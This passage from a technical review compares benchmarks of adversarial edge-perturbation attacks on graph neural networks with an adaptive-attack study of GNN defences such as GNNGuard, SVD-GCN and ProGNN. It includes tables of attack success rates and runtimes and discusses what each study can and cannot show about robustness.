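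Ngo and colleagues suggest that defences guard against the kinds of edges that optimised attacks choose, and that L1D-RND chooses other kinds. Its preference for well-connected nodes also matters, since purely random changes did about 13 points less damage to GRAND. A version of the baseline that only added edges often did more damage than the full version. GRAND's long-range mixing may explain this, because one link to a hub brings a large part of the graph within a few steps of the target.

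### Heterophilous and large graphs

The two heterophilous graphs, Squirrel and Chameleon, are networks of Wikipedia pages. The next table shows how often a GCN with fixed weights misclassified targets on these graphs and on arXiv, the large citation graph.

| Attack | Squirrel, 1 edge | Squirrel, 5 edges | Chameleon, 1 edge | Chameleon, 5 edges | arXiv, 1 edge | arXiv, 5 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
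| L1D-RND | 24.9 | 71.5 | 21.9 | 66.5 | 16.0 | 36.7 |
| SGA | 52.0 | 66.8 | 45.5 | 55.3 | 36.7 | 58.7 |
| FGA | 62.4 | 71.6 | 62.4 | 61.1 | – | – |
| GOttack | 13.3 | 13.6 | 23.5 | 22.8 | – | – |
| PGD | 47.7 | 64.8 | 44.0 | 59.5 | – | – |
| Nettack | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 6.3 | – | – |
| PR-BCD | 69.9 | 73.1 | 58.0 | 73.5 | 23.3 | 39.3 |

Nettack, the best attack on the homophilous graphs, almost never succeeded on the two heterophilous graphs. Heterophily alone does not explain this, because FGA also uses a GCN to select its changes and was the strongest attack overall on these two graphs.

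The high one-edge rates are also surprising, because Squirrel has more than 40 edges per node and one extra neighbour should have little effect on an average. The tuning procedure may explain them, since it could choose a GCN that sums its neighbours' values or takes their maximum, and neither dilutes an extreme neighbour. L1D-RND's one-edge result on Squirrel is especially unreliable, with a standard deviation of 33 points, which is larger than the rate.

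On the arXiv graph, Ngo and colleagues stopped any run that exceeded 120 hours, and only three attacks on two models produced full results. SGA was the strongest at every budget. With a budget of five edges, it fooled GraphSAGE on 71% of targets. PR-BCD fooled it on 28%, less than the baseline's 35%. These results come from a single data split.

The next table gives the number of seconds each attack took on 50 targets.

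| Attack | Cora, 1 edge | PubMed, 1 edge | PubMed, 5 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| FGA | 0.4 | 14 | 59 |
| SGA | 17 | 18 | 20 |
| GOttack | 8 | 154 | 554 |
| PR-BCD | 159 | 174 | 173 |
| Nettack | 20 | 424 | 1,754 |
| PGD | 111 | 4,115 | 3,689 |

SGA's running time hardly depends on the size of the graph or the budget, because it searches only near the target, while Nettack's grows with both. On the arXiv graph, Nettack needed about 21 minutes to choose one edge for one target, or more than 17 hours for 50 targets. SGA took half a second per target. FGA and PGD could not run on this graph because they store a value for every pair of nodes, which for FGA would have taken more than 100 GB of memory.

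### Nine defences against uninformed attackers

The following table gives the average success rate of the seven attacks on Cora with one changed edge. The figures for the undefended GCN are averages of the rates in the earlier table.

| Model | How the defence works | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | no defence | 26.7% | 29.4% |
| RobustGCN | represents nodes as probability distributions and trusts uncertain ones less | 26.8% | 30.2% |
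| NoisyGNN | adds random noise to the network | 23.7% | 26.1% |
| ElasticGNN | smooths values along edges but tolerates a few large differences | 22.5% | 25.7% |
| GCORN | constrains the weight matrices to limit how far changes spread | 22.3% | 22.7% |
| Jaccard-GCN | deletes edges between nodes with few shared features | 20.8% | 24.0% |
| GARNET | rebuilds the graph from its dominant patterns | 18.9% | 20.5% |
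| RUNG | weakens or removes edges across which values differ greatly | 18.6% | 18.8% |
| GRAND | trains for consistent predictions under random changes | 16.3% | 20.8% |
| GNNGuard | weakens or removes edges between dissimilar nodes in each layer | 7.4% | 8.2% |

RobustGCN gave no protection in this test, and most of the other defenses gave only a little. GNNGuard was clearly the best, and it also led on Citeseer and PubMed. Its advantage shrank as the attack budget grew. With five edge changes and retraining, Nettack fooled it on 28% of the Cora targets.

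Ngo and colleagues' detailed results suggest that defences cope worse with poisoning than with evasion, although the researchers write the opposite. With five edges on Cora, retraining raised Nettack's success rate against ElasticGNN from 55% to 63%, and against GNNGuard from 25% to 28%.

A poor model can also have a low attack success rate, because attacks target only nodes that the model classified correctly beforehand. On Chameleon, GNNGuard removed all the edges, and every attack scored exactly zero. A network without edges would get the same result, however inaccurate it was. FGA and PGD also scored exactly zero against NoisyGNN on PubMed at every budget, even after retraining, while Nettack reached 61%. Those zeros look more like failed runs than robustness, and they lower NoisyGNN's averages on that graph.

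### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence it targets. MiBTack, for example, did much more damage to Jaccard-GCN when restricted to edges that the defence's similarity filter would keep.

Mujkanovic and colleagues found that almost none of the GNN defences published by then had been tested against attacks of this kind. They sorted 49 defences by method and selected seven before running any experiments, mostly a highly cited one from each category. The seven were Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, ProGNN, GRAND, GNNGuard, RGCN (the defence called RobustGCN above) and Soft-Median-GDC. Their attacker knows the data, the model, its weights and every defensive measure.

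They built each attack in stages, first working out what the defence relied on and trying simple tests, such as reusing false edges from a successful attack on a related model. Then they ran a gradient attack on the defended model itself. If part of the defence blocked the gradients or made them unstable, they replaced or removed that part while planning the attack, but restored the full defence for the final test. Finally, they chose a loss that avoids wasting changes on nodes already misclassified, and tuned the attack's settings.

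SVD-GCN shows why this takes more than rerunning a standard attack. It replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps the graph's main patterns and discards finer detail. Nettack wastes much of its budget on edges that the approximation discards, and gradients through the approximation are too unstable to guide a search. If $\delta A$ contains the attacker's changes and $\mathrm{LRA}$ is the approximation, the researchers used the substitute

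$$\mathrm{LRA}(A + \delta A) \;\approx\; \mathrm{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ \mathrm{Weight}(A)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The weight of each possible edge measures how well it fits the graph's main patterns, and therefore how likely it is to survive the approximation. The first term does not depend on the attacker's changes, so the gradient is simple to compute and favours edges that will survive.

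ProGNN learns a cleaned-up graph along with the model's weights. Attacks planned on one trained copy of it worked only if the victim started training from the same random numbers. The researchers solved this by training several copies and using a randomly chosen one at each step of the attack.

On Cora-ML, all seven defences were less robust than their original papers had reported. Adaptive attacks reduced accuracy much more than non-adaptive ones did, in both evasion and poisoning, whether they targeted single nodes or the whole test set. SVD-GCN did worst, with its accuracy falling to 24% in one comparison and 9% in another. Most of the defences were little or no better than an undefended GCN, and some were worse. The non-adaptive attacks were already stronger than those researchers normally use, so a weak baseline does not explain the gap.

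### Reading the two studies together

Ngo and colleagues left out attacks tailored to each defence because they wanted to model attackers and defenders who do not know each other's methods. Their figures are useful for estimating what an outsider with a standard attack could do, but not the worst case. For example, the 7% success rate against GNNGuard on Cora comes from attacks that were not designed to get past its similarity check. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested four of the same defences (GNNGuard, GRAND, Jaccard-GCN and RobustGCN) and found weaknesses in all of them.

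The benchmark includes one partial test of adaptation, in which PR-BCD used the defended model's own gradients. Ngo and colleagues report only marginal differences from the ordinary version. On the homophilous graphs, however, they ran this test on ElasticGNN and RobustGCN, not on GNNGuard. A small difference is also weak evidence of robustness unless someone has checked whether the defence makes the gradients unreliable, which was the problem with SVD-GCN.

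A baseline that uses no information about GRAND can nearly double the success rate of the best published attack on it with three edges, so the published attacks must be far from the worst case.

The adaptive study has the opposite limitation. Few real attackers know a model's weights and every detail of its defence, so the study measures how badly a defence can fail, not how often it would. Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge that non-adaptive attacks also matter for security. They released the altered graphs from their attacks as a quick first test for new defences. Failing on these graphs shows that a defence is not robust, but a defence that passes still needs to be tested with an attack designed against it.

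*GPROMPTSHIELD* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies models that are trained on clean graphs and then stay fixed. The owner adapts such a model to a new graph by learning small vectors, called prompts, which are added to the node features. An attacker who has altered the new graph can mislead this learning. The defence gives separate prompts to nodes with few edges, nodes that differ from their neighbours, and nodes at the ends of edges that a detector flags as suspicious.

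Song and colleagues report that their prompts are more resilient to both Metattack and adaptive attacks. But they describe adaptive attacks that earlier researchers designed for seven older types of defence. If those are the attacks they used, the test resembles the quick check with ready-made graphs. An attacker who targeted this defence could look for false neighbours with similar features, or edges that the detector does not flag.
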